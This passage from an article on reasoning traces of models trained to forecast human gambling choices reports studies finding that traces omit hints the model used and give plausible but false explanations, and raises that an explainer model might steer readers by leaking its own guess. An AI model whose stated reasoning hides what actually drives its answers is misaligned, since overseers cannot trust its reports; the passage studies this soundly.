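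In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found similar omissions in newer models. They included hints about the answers in their questions and looked at the cases in which a model used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Training with rewards for correct answers made the reasoning traces more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

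Zhu and colleagues reward accurate forecasts similarly, so their traces may also leave things out. A researcher could test this by always listing the more popular gamble first during training. If the model's forecasts came to depend on the order, a faithful trace would include the order as a reason for the forecast.

### Whether the text is true of people

Zhu and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4.1, to label the psychological ideas in the trained model's reasoning. Average payoff (expected value) and risk aversion were by far the most common, each accounting for roughly a third of the reasoning steps. Loss aversion and a preference for guaranteed outcomes came next. The researchers suggest that theorists should pay more attention to rational accounts of choice, since a rational gambler would calculate the average payoff.

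These counts are weak evidence about people, because an idea can appear often without affecting the forecast much. The model also compared average payoffs and discussed attitudes to risk before training, so the counts partly reflect what it already tended to write.

Researchers can better test whether the model's explanations are true by training it on artificial choices, because they know how those choices were generated. Zhu and colleagues did this with three datasets. In the first, everyone chose the gamble with the higher average payoff. The model's explanations soon focused on average payoffs, but risk aversion remained the second most common idea even though it played no part in the choices. In the second dataset, the share of people choosing each gamble was random. The model came to predict 50% every time, and its reasoning degenerated into gibberish in several languages.

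The third dataset was simulated with only one rule, complexity aversion, which is a preference for the gamble with fewer possible outcomes. Two thirds of the simulated people chose option A if it had one outcome and option B had two, whatever the amounts and probabilities. The model learned to predict these choices with an average error of about 3 percentage points (a reward approaching 0.97 out of 1). Yet complexity aversion rose only from about 16th to about 6th place among the ideas mentioned in its reasoning.

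A psychologist who read these traces without knowing the rule would therefore find about five false explanations more often than the true one. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the instructions, which still described the task as predicting human choices. The reasoning does adapt to the data, as they infer from the rise, but accurate forecasts were not enough to make the true rule stand out.

Some false explanations may survive training because they lead to similar forecasts. A gamble with a single outcome is also a sure thing, so a preference for certainty predicts many of the same choices as complexity aversion. Their predictions differ when both gambles are risky. If one has two outcomes and the other has four, two thirds of people still choose the simpler one under the rule, even though neither offers certainty. Training would favour the true explanation only to the extent that such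 problems were common and the false one led to worse forecasts on them.

Human data pose a further problem because the model predicts the share of people who choose each option, not individual choices. If 71% of people choose option B, everyone may be undecided but lean towards B, or 71% may be sure of B and the rest sure of A. The trace "people are somewhat averse to risk" fits both cases.

Researchers could test an explanation of real choices by changing the problem in a way that should affect those choices only if the explanation is right. In the example above, they could replace the 10% chance of $92 with a 5% chance of $91 and a 5% chance of $93. The average payoff stays at $31.70 and the risk barely changes, but the gamble now has three outcomes. If complexity deters people, fewer should choose the gamble.

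The explanations a language model can give also depend on what it already knows. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the training with a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, it did not calculate average payoffs in its reasoning, and its error was .0526. The same model's error was .0162 when they fine-tuned it without reasoning, so it could learn the choices but not put into words what mattered. The researchers think their reward mostly brings out theories that a model has already absorbed. A model would probably not have invented prospect theory, the influential account of risky choice that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, if it had been trained only on earlier texts.

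### Whether readers find the text convincing

Zhu and colleagues also asked 20 volunteers, mostly graduate students and researchers, to compare reasoning from the trained and untrained models. Half of the volunteers worked in psychology or cognitive science. Each saw ten problems with both models' reasoning side by side, without the models' forecasts, and chose the more reasonable of the two. They chose the trained model's reasoning in 61.5% of trials, with a standard error of 5.2 points.

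The preference was modest, the sample was small, and the raters judged only how reasonable the text seemed. They had no data on what people chose, so they could have preferred a trace that fluently described the wrong cause, especially if it named an effect they knew from textbooks.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 rate many more answers in the role of an expert. Its scores rose slightly early in training, levelled off, and fell a little towards the end. The trained model's errors on new problems were lowest late in training, so the most accurate version of the model did not produce the highest-rated answers.

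### Explanations trained to be useful

An explanation can also help readers judge correctly, which is different from convincing them. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write such explanations in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*. Their readers had to decide whether a person or an AI had written a short social-media post. The explanations only listed features to look for, such as a certain kind of phrase, without giving a verdict.

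The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers who saw explanations by several leading language models. The volunteers were right only 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. The researchers used these decisions to train a simulator that predicts how readers will respond to a given post and explanation. It then supplied the reward for training the model that writes explanations:

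reward = 1 + ln(q), with a minimum of −5

Here q is the simulated probability that a reader judges the post correctly. An explanation with q = 0.6 receives a reward of 0.49, and one with q = 0.3 receives −0.20. The researchers also penalized long explanations and large departures from the original model.

They then randomly assigned 693 new participants to explanations from this model or from one of three models trained in other ways. Estimated accuracy was 63.7% with the new method and 55.1% when the simulator had learned from a language model's decisions instead of people's. It was 51.0% when training had favoured explanations that a language model judged to be better, so those explanations were almost no use to readers. That language model had chosen explanations that hinted at a human author in over 83% of cases, even for posts written by AI.

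The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much the best ones improved on readers' unaided judgement. Higher accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean better understanding. Shu and colleagues give two possible hints for the same AI-written post, in which someone is "pumped but pretty nervous" about a new job. One cites the neatly balanced emotions as a sign of an AI, and the other cites the informal language as a sign of a person. A model that can recognise AI-written text could raise readers' accuracy by choosing hints that reveal its own guess. Researchers could test whether readers had learned to recognise such text themselves by having them judge new posts without explanations.

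The same test would suit explanations of human choices. Readers could study a model's traces for some gambles and then predict on their own what share of people would choose each option in new ones. With the artificial data on complexity aversion, readers would learn from a useful trace to expect two thirds of people to choose a gamble with two outcomes over one with four, even if the one with four paid more on average. Readers who had learned mainly about average payoffs would predict the opposite.
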